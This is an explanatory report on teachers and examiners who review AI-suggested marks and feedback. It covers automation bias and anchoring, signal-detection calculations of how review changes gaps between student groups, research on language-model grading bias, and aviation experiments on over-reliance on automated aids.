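# Human reviewers of AI outputs in education: bias, over-reliance and training

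## Who reviews AI outputs in education and what can go wrong

Schools, universities and exam bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest marks, draft feedback and flag students for attention, and they often promise that a person checks the results. A *reviewer* is a person who examines an AI output and accepts, changes or rejects it. *Human oversight* is broader and covers all the ways people monitor an AI system and can intervene in what it does. It is partly meant to ensure fairness, so a reviewer should notice and correct the result if the software treats one group of students worse than another.

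Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*, a help page from the company behind Canvas, explains how teachers can use AI to grade work on the platform, which many schools and universities use to run their courses. The teacher opens a student's essay and clicks a button, and the software fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion in the rubric. The teacher can change any rating, rewrite any comment or clear everything and start again, and must review and approve the whole evaluation before submitting it. Suppose the suggested ratings add up to 12 out of 20, but the teacher, reading the essay, had been thinking of about 15. Nothing on the screen shows which score is right. The teacher may have overlooked a weakness, or the software may have marked down an unusual but sound argument.

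Canvas users worldwide have had access to this feature since April 2026, but it is off by default (Instructure, 2026). Arizona State University offers a similar tool to some of its instructors, who can also edit, accept or override each draft grade, according to ASU's *PowerGrader* page. In a survey described in FE News' *Digital Assessment*, more than 60% of awarding organisations, which set and certify qualifications, called AI-assisted marking a priority.

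The workload that makes these tools attractive also limits how much reviewers can check. Copeland (2026) calculates in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that an instructor who reads 1,500 words from each of 50 students and writes 200 words back to each handles 85,000 words for one assignment. A reviewer who reads every essay in full before judging the suggested mark saves little of that time, while one who skims to save more has much less evidence for judging the mark.

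### The outputs and the people who check them

Marks are only one of the things that people review. The usual pattern for five common outputs looks like this, though institutions differ.

| AI output | Usual reviewer | When | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark | Teacher, lecturer or examiner | Before the student sees the mark | The mark itself |
| Draft feedback | Teacher or lecturer | Before the student sees the feedback | Every word |
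| At-risk flag (a prediction that a student may fail or drop out) | Tutor, adviser or counsellor | During the term | Whether to contact or refer the student; seldom the prediction |
| Misconduct or exam-proctoring flag | Teacher or invigilator, then a panel or exam body | After the work or the exam | Whether to open a case, the finding and the penalty |
| Admissions ranking | Admissions officer or committee | Before offers go out | Who gets an offer; sometimes the order of the list |

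Reviewers usually have full formal authority over marks. Ofqual (2024), England's exam regulator, does not accept AI as the sole marker in regulated qualifications, so a person has to make the judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* extends this requirement to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

A reviewer has the same power over AI-generated feedback as over a suggested mark, but checking feedback takes longer. A teacher can quickly compare a suggested 12 with their own mark, but has to check each sentence of feedback against the essay. The software also lacks context about students that the teacher has. *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports that Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford University, gives this as a reason not to leave the decisions to AI.

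At a webinar held by the American Educational Research Association and the news organisation The 74, Lee also urged teachers to add their own comments and scores to guard against bias.

At-risk flags and admissions rankings determine what the reviewer looks at. An adviser who works through a list of flagged students does not see the struggling students the system missed, and an admissions officer short of time may not open the files at the bottom of a ranking. Reviewers cannot change some outputs. Harvard DCE's *Canvas* (2026) page describes a dashboard that rates how relevant and thoughtful students' discussion posts are. Only staff see the ratings, and nobody can edit them. The ratings do not alter grades, but a low one could still affect how the instructor views the student's next essay.

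Misconduct decisions carry the heaviest consequences. LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says* reports 100 proven cases of AI-related plagiarism in England's main school qualifications in summer 2025. Penalties can include the loss of a whole qualification. Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, considers teachers' knowledge of their pupils the best defence, because they can tell when coursework does not match earlier work. Relying on that knowledge to review a flag also carries a risk, because a teacher who thinks an essay is too good for a pupil may be judging by the pupil's record or by what they expect of pupils like that one.

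People with a formal oversight role may also be unable to change the outcome. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise exam grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, with disadvantaged students affected most. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a means of overriding the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the role. A teacher using Canvas can override the system, but whether they have the information and freedom to do so depends on the time available and on how the school treats people who disagree with the software.

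### Approving each output, watching for exceptions and auditing in bulk

Canvas asks the teacher to approve every output. This gives a person some chance of catching each error before it reaches a student, but it is hard to keep up. Jisc, the UK's education technology agency, piloted AI marking tools with staff from 38 colleges and universities. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* lists the difficulty of keeping a human in the loop among the early findings. Parallel marking, in which a person and the software both mark the same work, helped, but it takes up much of the time saved.

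Other institutions let the software handle routine cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from the e-Assessment Association, a trade body, describes a project in which responses the AI marked with low confidence went automatically to a human. The AI's marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. This approach depends on reliable confidence measures, but Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, warns that those of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their real accuracy. If a system undermarks one group of students' essays with high confidence, those essays never reach a reviewer. An overall agreement rate also does not show which students' work the AI marked differently from the benchmark.

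An auditor looks at results for a whole cohort, such as the average gap between AI marks and examiners' marks for each group of students. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. They also include compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Bulk audits are especially useful for detecting bias. To a teacher with one essay, a suggestion two marks too low looks like an ordinary difference of opinion, but an auditor with a thousand essays can see if those low suggestions fall mostly on one group. However, an audit helps the students already affected only if somebody re-marks their work. Williamson leaves open whether a regulator should accept such statistical monitoring as meaningful human oversight.

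AI can also check human marking. Bauckham told members of parliament that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. A person then reviews the AI's alert about a colleague's marks.

### How a reviewer's judgement goes wrong

*Automation bias* means giving automated advice more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. The teacher in the opening case shows this bias when they enter 12 because the software produced it, despite having good reasons for 15. When reviewers accept outputs in this way, the process is in effect automated, even though a person is involved. EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

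Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, such as keeping the unjustified 12. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Instructure warns that its Canvas tool does not verify factual claims, assess the credibility of cited sources or flag harmful or sensitive content. A teacher who reads only the suggested comments could therefore miss an invented reference, or a passage in which a student describes being in danger at home.

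*Anchoring* occurs when a number that reviewers have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. A teacher who would have given an essay 15 sees the AI's 12, reconsiders the essay honestly and settles on 14. A colleague's 12 could have had the same effect. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person being judged. For example, a teacher accepts a 12 for a boy from a group of whom they expect little, but raises an equally doubtful 12 for a girl they think of as able.

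Anchoring, automation bias and selective adherence can look identical in a single marking session, but an experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time. If some teachers are told that the suggested mark of 12 came from a colleague and others that it came from AI, the influence common to both groups is anchoring. Any extra influence from the AI label suggests automation bias, unless the software really is the better marker. To test for selective adherence, the experimenter keeps the mark and the label the same and changes the name on the essay. The distinction matters for fairness because a teacher who relies equally on every suggestion passes on any bias the software has, while a teacher who relies on suggestions selectively can create a difference between groups of students where the software had none.

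Reviewers can also show *algorithm aversion*, giving automated advice less weight than its reliability justifies. For example, a lecturer might see the software make one mistake and ignore its suggestions for the rest of the term. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Two rates measure a reviewer's accuracy. If 20 of 100 suggested marks are wrong and a teacher catches 12 of them, the teacher's *hit rate* is 60%. If the teacher also wrongly changes 4 of the 80 correct marks, the *false alarm rate* is 5%. Calculating either rate requires knowing which marks were wrong, so a department might plant *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among real outputs, and count how many its markers find. Researchers who suspect that a reviewer is prejudiced sometimes use an *implicit association test* (IAT), a timed sorting task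 meant to measure how strongly a person links a group with a trait. For example, a teacher might sort names typical of two ethnic groups together with words for diligence and laziness, while researchers compare how quickly the teacher sorts different pairings.

### What review can do to a biased output

Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang had OpenAI's GPT-4o score essays. The difference between its marks and human marks varied with the writer's predicted race or ethnicity, and the researchers could not determine which features of the writing caused this. A later model may behave differently, and Williamson advises gathering evidence for each qualification and each population of students. Errors can also favour students. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI marks tended to be too generous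 by human standards, and few students will appeal against a mark that is too high.

The *group gap* measures unequal treatment as the difference between two groups of students in how often the final decision is wrong. If 10% of final marks are wrong in one group and 20% in another, the gap is 10 percentage points. The direction of the errors also matters, because the gap is zero whenever the error rates are equal, even if every error in one group is too generous and every error in the other is too harsh. Measuring the gap also requires a standard of correctness, usually a mark agreed by experienced examiners, and any prejudice those examiners share will not show up.

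Suppose experienced examiners would give the essay in the opening case 15, but the software suggests 12 because it penalises phrasing common among students who speak another language at home. The teacher may correct the mark to 15 or let the 12 stand. The teacher may also dismiss the suggestion, mark the essay afresh and still give it 12 because of low expectations of the student, so that the teacher's bias replaces the software's. With another essay, for which the software rightly suggests 15, the teacher may wrongly lower the mark to 13. Gaube and colleagues caution that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

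Ordinary records do not distinguish these outcomes. An unchanged mark may be a correct suggestion or a missed error, and a changed one may be a correction, a replacement or a correct mark made wrong. Agilix Labs' *BusyBee Reaches 3 Million K-12 Submissions* (2026), a press release for a grading tool used in American schools, reports that teachers approve 63% of suggested grades without edits, up from 48% at launch. The company presents the rise as growing trust, but better suggestions or less careful reading by teachers could produce the same rise. The figure also does not show whether the approved grades were right.

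Studies of human review therefore need to test two things. The first is whether review narrows the gap between groups of students, compared with the software's output alone. An experiment on teachers' grading can test this directly, since the researchers know which suggestions are wrong and whose essays they concern. The second is whether training helps reviewers catch more of the wrong outputs for the students most disadvantaged by the software, without wrongly changing more of the right ones.

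## What a reviewer must do for bias to fall

For bias to fall, a reviewer has to correct enough of the mistakes that hurt the worse-served group of students, without making too many correct marks wrong. We can calculate how much is enough with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI outputs, treating wrong outputs as the signal and correct ones as the noise.

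A teacher who reads an essay next to a suggested mark forms an impression of how wrong the mark is. Wrong marks usually give a stronger impression of error than correct ones, but not always. *Sensitivity* is how well the teacher's impressions separate wrong marks from correct ones. The *criterion* is how strong the impression of error has to be before the teacher changes the mark. A new lecturer and a head of department may have the same sensitivity, but the lecturer might change a mark only when certain, while the head of department changes it on a hunch.

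Both measures follow from the hit rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If a teacher catches half of the wrong marks and wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones, z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −1.64, so d′ is 1.64. A teacher with a d′ of 0 changes correct and wrong marks at the same rate. The usual measure of the criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. For the first teacher, c is 0.82, and a positive value means the teacher leans towards leaving marks alone.

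### From hit rates to the group gap

If a share p of the AI's marks is wrong, the share wrong after review is:

p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the correct marks the reviewer wrongly changes. The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches a wrong mark always replaces it with the right one, so real results will be somewhat worse.

Suppose the AI wrongly marks 10% of essays from group A and 20% from group B. Whether this gap narrows depends on who reviews the essays.

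| Review | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| H = 50% and F = 5% for both groups | 9.5% | 14% | 4.5 points |
| H = 70% for A and 30% for B, F = 5% for both | 7.5% | 18% | 10.5 points |
| H = 79% and F = 20% for both groups | 20.1% | 20.2% | 0.1 points |

If a reviewer catches half the errors in each group, the gap between the groups shrinks by more than half. Group A gains very little, because for every 100 of its essays the reviewer corrects 5 wrong marks and makes 4.5 correct ones wrong. Review lowers the number of errors in a group only if the reviewer corrects more marks than they make wrong, which means pH must be larger than (1 − p)F.

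The gap grows, however, if the reviewer catches 70% of the errors in group A but only 30% in group B. This could happen because the teacher knows group A's way of writing better, or because the teacher accepts low marks more readily for students in group B (selective adherence). If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate still falls, from 15% to 12.75%, so a school that tracked only total accuracy would call the review a success. Reviewing both groups with equal care narrows a gap that the software created but rarely closes it. To close the gap here, the reviewer would have to catch 82.5% of the errors in group B, which is more than they catch in group A.

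The last row of the table describes a teacher with the same sensitivity as the one who caught half the errors, but with a lower criterion. A teacher might become this suspicious after hearing that the AI is biased. The gap almost disappears, but only because the teacher has wrongly changed so many correct marks that group A's errors have doubled. Group B is no better off than without review. Anyone judging a review process therefore needs to look at each group's error rate as well as the gap.

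These calculations also depend on what counts as wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that reviewers need a standard of fairness before they can look for unfairness. One standard is whether a mark matches what experienced examiners would give. Another is whether a different student would have received the same mark for the same essay. If the software takes one mark off every student, it fails the first standard but meets the second, and a teacher who hasn't been told which standard to use may apply either.

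### Why reviewers miss more errors as errors become rarer

A moderate doubt is a good reason to change a mark when one mark in five is wrong, but when only one in fifty is wrong, the same doubt is much more likely to be a false alarm, and a sensible reviewer learns to ignore it. The reviewer then needs stronger doubt before changing a mark and catches a smaller share of the wrong ones, despite being as good as ever at judging essays.

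The next table shows the size of this effect by comparing two reviewers with a d′ of 1.64. One keeps a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the other adjusts the criterion to minimize total mistakes.

| AI marks that are wrong | Wrong after review, fixed habits | Hit rate, adjusted criterion | Wrong after review, adjusted criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 49% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 30% | 8.4% |
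| 5% | 7.3% | 17% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 6% | 1.9% |

Once the AI gets 95% of marks right, the reviewer with fixed habits does more harm than good. The reviewer who adjusts does no harm, but catches only one error in six, and about one in sixteen when the AI is 98% accurate. In these figures, a missed error and a correct mark wrongly changed count as equally bad. A university that considers missed errors worse, such as in marks that decide a degree, should want its reviewers to stay more suspicious, even if that means some extra false alarms.

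Gaube and colleagues note that oversight often involves long periods of passive monitoring, and that people are poor at staying vigilant during such work. A teacher who has approved forty good suggestions in a row may stop reading closely, which lowers their sensitivity to errors and raises their criterion for flagging them.

Better software can therefore leave some students worse off. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the students, and the reviewer's trust in the AI depends on its error rate across all the essays. If the AI's error rate is 10% for group A and 20% for group B, about 15% of group B's marks are wrong after review. If an update then cuts the rate for group A to 2% but leaves group B's at 20%, the reviewer sees far fewer errors and trusts the software more, so almost 18% of group B's marks are wrong after review.

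A reviewer can escape this trade-off only by becoming more sensitive. That takes more time per essay or better evidence, such as a mark the teacher gave before seeing the AI's. Seeded errors may also help by making mistakes less rare.

### Bias that a single essay does not reveal

An attentive reviewer could notice some biases in a single essay. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 essays and rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, trying to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, open models from Meta and Alibaba, then graded every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore style. Llama took 1.9 points off informal essays and 1.35 off those with non-native phrasing, while Qwen took off 1.2 and 0.9. The same changes made almost no difference to the grades for mathematics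 and programming answers. The sample is small, and slang may weaken an argument a little. Still, a teacher who knows about the pattern could spot a loss of nearly two points out of ten, unless they also mistake formal prose for good reasoning.

Smaller biases are much harder to see. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B adapted for marking on 12,100 TOEFL English test essays by speakers of 11 first languages. Human raters had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish between 0.21 and 0.33 points more, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The model marks in half-point steps, so the average difference is less than one step and too small to notice in a single essay.

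The model put 86% of German speakers' high-band essays in the high band, but only 52% of Japanese speakers'. Its overall agreement with the human bands was still slightly better for Japanese speakers, at 79.1% against 76.5%, because it tended to rate German speakers' medium essays too high and Japanese speakers' high essays too low. An audit that compared only overall error rates would not have shown any problem for Japanese speakers.

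Gayed is cautious about calling this bias. The bands are wide, and European-language writers may cluster near the top of each one, so the model could be detecting a real difference in quality. Checking this would require the raters' original scores, which are not in the public data. Gayed did rule out the mix of essays used to adapt the model as an explanation, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them (56 and 52), yet the model scored the two groups in opposite directions.

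Johnson and Zhang's test of GPT-4o shows how a visible error can hide a smaller one. According to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*, GPT-4o gave 13,121 school essays an average of 2.8 out of 6, while human raters gave them 3.7. The difference was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 for Asian American students. A teacher might notice that the software is harsh and add a point to every mark, which would leave the extra deduction for Asian American students in place. The cause may be how the model grades excellent work, since Asian American students wrote the strongest essays on average and GPT-4o gave three top marks where humans gave 732. Some earlier automated systems marked Asian students too generously.

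### Feedback that changes with the student

Feedback can be biased even when every sentence in it is reasonable. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 3) to comment several times on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. For each essay, they changed only the description of the student. One prompt gave no description, while others said, for example, that the student was Black, White, female, unmotivated or an English language learner.

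The researchers then looked for words that each description made more common. When the prompt described an English learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and vocabulary and less about evidence and argument. Words typical of this feedback rose from about 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. When the prompt described a Black student, the models used words such as "powerful" and "experience" more often, and words such as "unclear" and "evidence" less often, than for a White student. Words typical of this feedback rose from about 1% to 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked the words for being more common in that feedback, but a near-tripling is large. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects, so the risk is greatest when a teacher describes the student or a tool draws on school records.

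A teacher who reviews such feedback might read a correct reminder to capitalize "I" that the student needs. The teacher cannot see that the AI would have asked about the evidence for the same essay's main claim if the student had been described differently. A reviewer who checks each comment for mistakes will approve the reminder, and the student will get less help with the argument.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, found related effects in newer models. They tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 essays and measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed when they altered a gender cue. Replacing male words in an essay with female ones, such as "he" with "she", changed the feedback of all six models by a small to medium amount, while the reverse had no clear effect.

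The researchers also told the models that the writer was John at a boys' school or Emily at a girls' school. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini and very large for Llama 3 8B, and they found none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. A shift in meaning is not necessarily harmful, but Du and colleagues read the comments and found more suggestions like "you could explore" under male cues and more instructions like "you must" under female ones.

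Descriptions of the student can also change marks. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) cites an older test by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on how the student's race, social background and schooling were described.

### What comparison in bulk adds

The smaller these biases are, the more outputs an auditor has to compare to find them. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared marks from Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS models with human marks and calculated the smallest sample that would reveal a consistent difference. Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to show it. With a full rubric, the same model's overall marks on another set of essays were only 0.05 points too low on average, and detecting this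 took 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in another.

Those samples show whether a model is too harsh on students in general. Detecting a difference of the same size between two groups takes roughly four times as many essays, because the auditor has to estimate two averages and compare them. A teacher with a class of 30 can do this only for the largest biases, but an exam body or a large university can also do it for smaller ones. The word patterns in Tan and colleagues' study also took about 300 essays per description to become stable.

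Gaube and colleagues say people should monitor some things, such as group fairness, in aggregate data over days or weeks instead of in individual decisions. The people who do this systemic oversight can also have the model retrained, change the task or stop using the tool for certain kinds of work.

Audits cannot replace real-time review, though. An audit may establish that a tool marks Japanese speakers too low on average, but not which of their essays deserve a higher mark. Audits and review are most useful when teachers and auditors share what they find. Teachers can report the kinds of comment they keep correcting, and auditors can tell teachers which errors to look for, which should help teachers detect them. Responsibilities also have to be clear. In a worked example from hiring, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two people with formal oversight duties would each leave the problem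 to the other. The same could happen if a teacher assumes that the university has tested the software while the university relies on teachers to catch its mistakes.

Software might give individual reviewers some of this wider view. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that warns people when a particular output may be unfair. At the least, a warning would prompt the reviewer to look again. With experience, reviewers might learn to predict where the system goes wrong. The warnings would need to be accurate, since false ones would push reviewers towards changing correct marks.

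### When the reviewer knows the group and the software does not

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that hiding a person's group, such as a student's gender or ethnicity, from biased software can increase *disparity* when someone with mistaken beliefs makes the final decision. Disparity is the difference in decisions about people who are alike except for their group, whereas the group gap compares how often the decisions are wrong for each group.

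In the model, the decision-maker starts with a belief about the gap between the groups, then adjusts it after seeing the software's prediction. Suppose students in group B score 1 mark lower on average than otherwise similar students in group A, but a teacher believes they score 3 marks lower. If the software decided alone, hiding students' group from it would reduce the disparity from 1 mark to 0.

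The result reverses when the teacher decides. A prediction that ignores the group is an average over both, so the teacher learns only how such students do in general. The teacher adjusts the estimates for both groups by the same amount, and the difference of 3 marks remains. With separate predictions for each group, the teacher would learn that the true difference is about 1 mark. The new disparity would be 1 × w + 3 × (1 − w), where w is the weight the teacher gives to this evidence. If the teacher weighs the evidence and the old belief equally, the disparity is 2 marks, and it gets closer to 1 as the software draws on more data.

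Gillis and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education and estimated how well that person had done on a mathematics test. They also saw the average score of similar test-takers, either for men and women combined or for the person's own gender. With the combined average, participants rated men higher overall, although women had done better. With separate averages, the difference between their estimates for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

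The preliminary analysis suggests that participants misunderstood how education and age relate to mathematics scores for each gender, rather than marking women down outright. They were not teachers, and the averages they saw were accurate. If the software's data are biased against one group, separate predictions would pass that bias on to the reviewer.

For schools, this finding seems to conflict with the one by Tan and colleagues, whose models produced stereotyped feedback when given a description of the student. The results differ because the software gave Gillis and colleagues' participants correct statistics that contradicted a false belief, while Tan and colleagues' language models added stereotypes of their own. In marking, it often makes sense to hide the student's group from both the software and the teacher, because the teacher's beliefs about a group can do little harm if the teacher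 does not know who wrote the essay. This is harder for feedback, at-risk flags and misconduct cases, where the reviewer is there partly because they know the student.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

The hit rate measures how well a reviewer performs, but not the conditions that make good performance possible. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if four conditions are all met. The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts these conditions from their paper.

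*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers might have enough causal power if they can overrule or disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Reviewers lack this power if the button they press changes nothing or a committee routinely ignores their objections.

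*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. This knowledge can be imperfect, and it can be social or cultural, such as knowing how speakers of another language tend to build an argument. A teacher may know enough to judge one essay and still lack epistemic access to a bias of a quarter of a point, unless somebody gives them audit results.

*Self-control* means that reviewers can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which requires them to be free to act and able to keep their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Approving hundreds of mostly correct marks could have the same effect, so reviewers' attention depends on their working conditions as well as their diligence.

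According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together are also enough to make someone morally responsible. It follows from their account that a well-meaning reviewer who cannot oversee a system effectively is not fully responsible for the harm. A university that gives a lecturer two minutes per essay cannot fairly blame the lecturer alone for a biased mark.

The fourth condition, *fitting intentions*, means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks the role exists to reduce. An admissions officer may have the power to change a ranking, good information about its flaws and plenty of time, but still leave it unchanged because it favours the kind of applicant the officer prefers.

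## Laboratory studies of over-reliance on automated advice

A reviewer who can override the software still has to keep paying attention to the evidence. Psychologists tested whether people in aircraft cockpits manage this long before schools had AI that could mark essays. The main experiments involved students in flight simulators, airline pilots, online workers and radiologists. None involved teachers, so the findings apply to marking only by analogy.

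### Simulated flights with and without an automated aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first experiment to compare people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, Skitka reports in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into the red.

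Half of the students also had an automated aid, which displayed messages describing events and how to respond to them. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were always right, and told those with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. Students could catch any of these mistakes by looking at another part of the screen.

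Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Errors of commission were more common. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aid nevertheless improved the students' total scores.

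| Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 (no instruction to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it did not. If they had kept relying on it to the same degree, it would have stopped improving their total accuracy once it failed on roughly one event in five. A school that looks only at total accuracy could therefore be right that an AI marking tool helps, even though its teachers miss many of the tool's mistakes that they would not have made themselves.

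The figure for missed events is stronger evidence of over-reliance than the 65% figure, because both groups faced the same six events. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so the 65% figure has no comparison group.

The students who followed bad instructions did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds (the correlations were 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission). The students were asked about this after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

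Skitka offered Aviation Today several explanations: people take mental shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task, feel less responsible for the result, and treat computers as authorities. The experiment could not show which of these mattered most.

Skitka's team later compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so a partner with no other task might have helped more. Still, the result suggests that schools may not reduce these errors by adding a second marker who sees the same AI suggestion as the first.

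Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulated flight described by Aviation Today, in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of the pilots still shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Why attention matters

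*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and argues that attention plays a central part in these errors. It connects automation bias with *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less closely than it needs. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a student busy with the joystick looks at the gauges less often if a computer is also monitoring them.

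On this account, a reviewer can miss an error without deciding to trust the software. A teacher who marks essays while answering messages from parents may intend to check each suggested mark but look closely only at the ones that seem odd. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though Skitka's results on training were more mixed.

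The 1999 experiment fits this explanation only in part. If the aid had freed the students' attention for flying, they should have kept the symbol closer to the target, but they did no better at this than the students without the aid, and they did not find the work any easier. They seem to have become less watchful without gaining anything elsewhere. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the errors result from the person, the situation and the automated system together.

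### When correcting an error takes extra work

Accepting a suggested mark usually takes less work than changing it, because a teacher who disagrees has to choose another mark and perhaps rewrite the comment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors.

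Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. Those who had to supply corrections missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics.

The extra work made workers less willing to reject a figure (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms) but did not noticeably reduce their ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones (their sensitivity). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes effort. This is true, but it omits that the same workers also left correct figures alone.

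Missed errors may matter more for bias in marking than overall accuracy does, because they could fall mainly on one group of students. Beck and colleagues propose having one group of reviewers judge the automated suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves work by approving an error. A school would need enough staff for both groups.

The type of error mattered much more than the extra work. Workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. They may have missed these errors because they didn't know enough to see that the AI was wrong, rather than because they trusted it too much. Reviewers of a marking tool could similarly find its arithmetic slips easier to catch than its misreading of an unusual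 argument.

Other results contradict common assumptions about over-reliance. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference to how people handled the next seven. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was too small or seemed out of reach, or because the workers were already trying as hard as they could. Errors did not generally slow people down, as they spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on those with correct ones (55 seconds).

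Among the workers who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more negative views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. However, suspicion was useful in this study because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. A sceptical teacher would gain much less from it with a tool that is usually right.

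The experiment also had no group that worked without the AI's suggestions, so it can show what leads people to make more or fewer corrections, but not whether the suggestions made them perform worse than they would have alone.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

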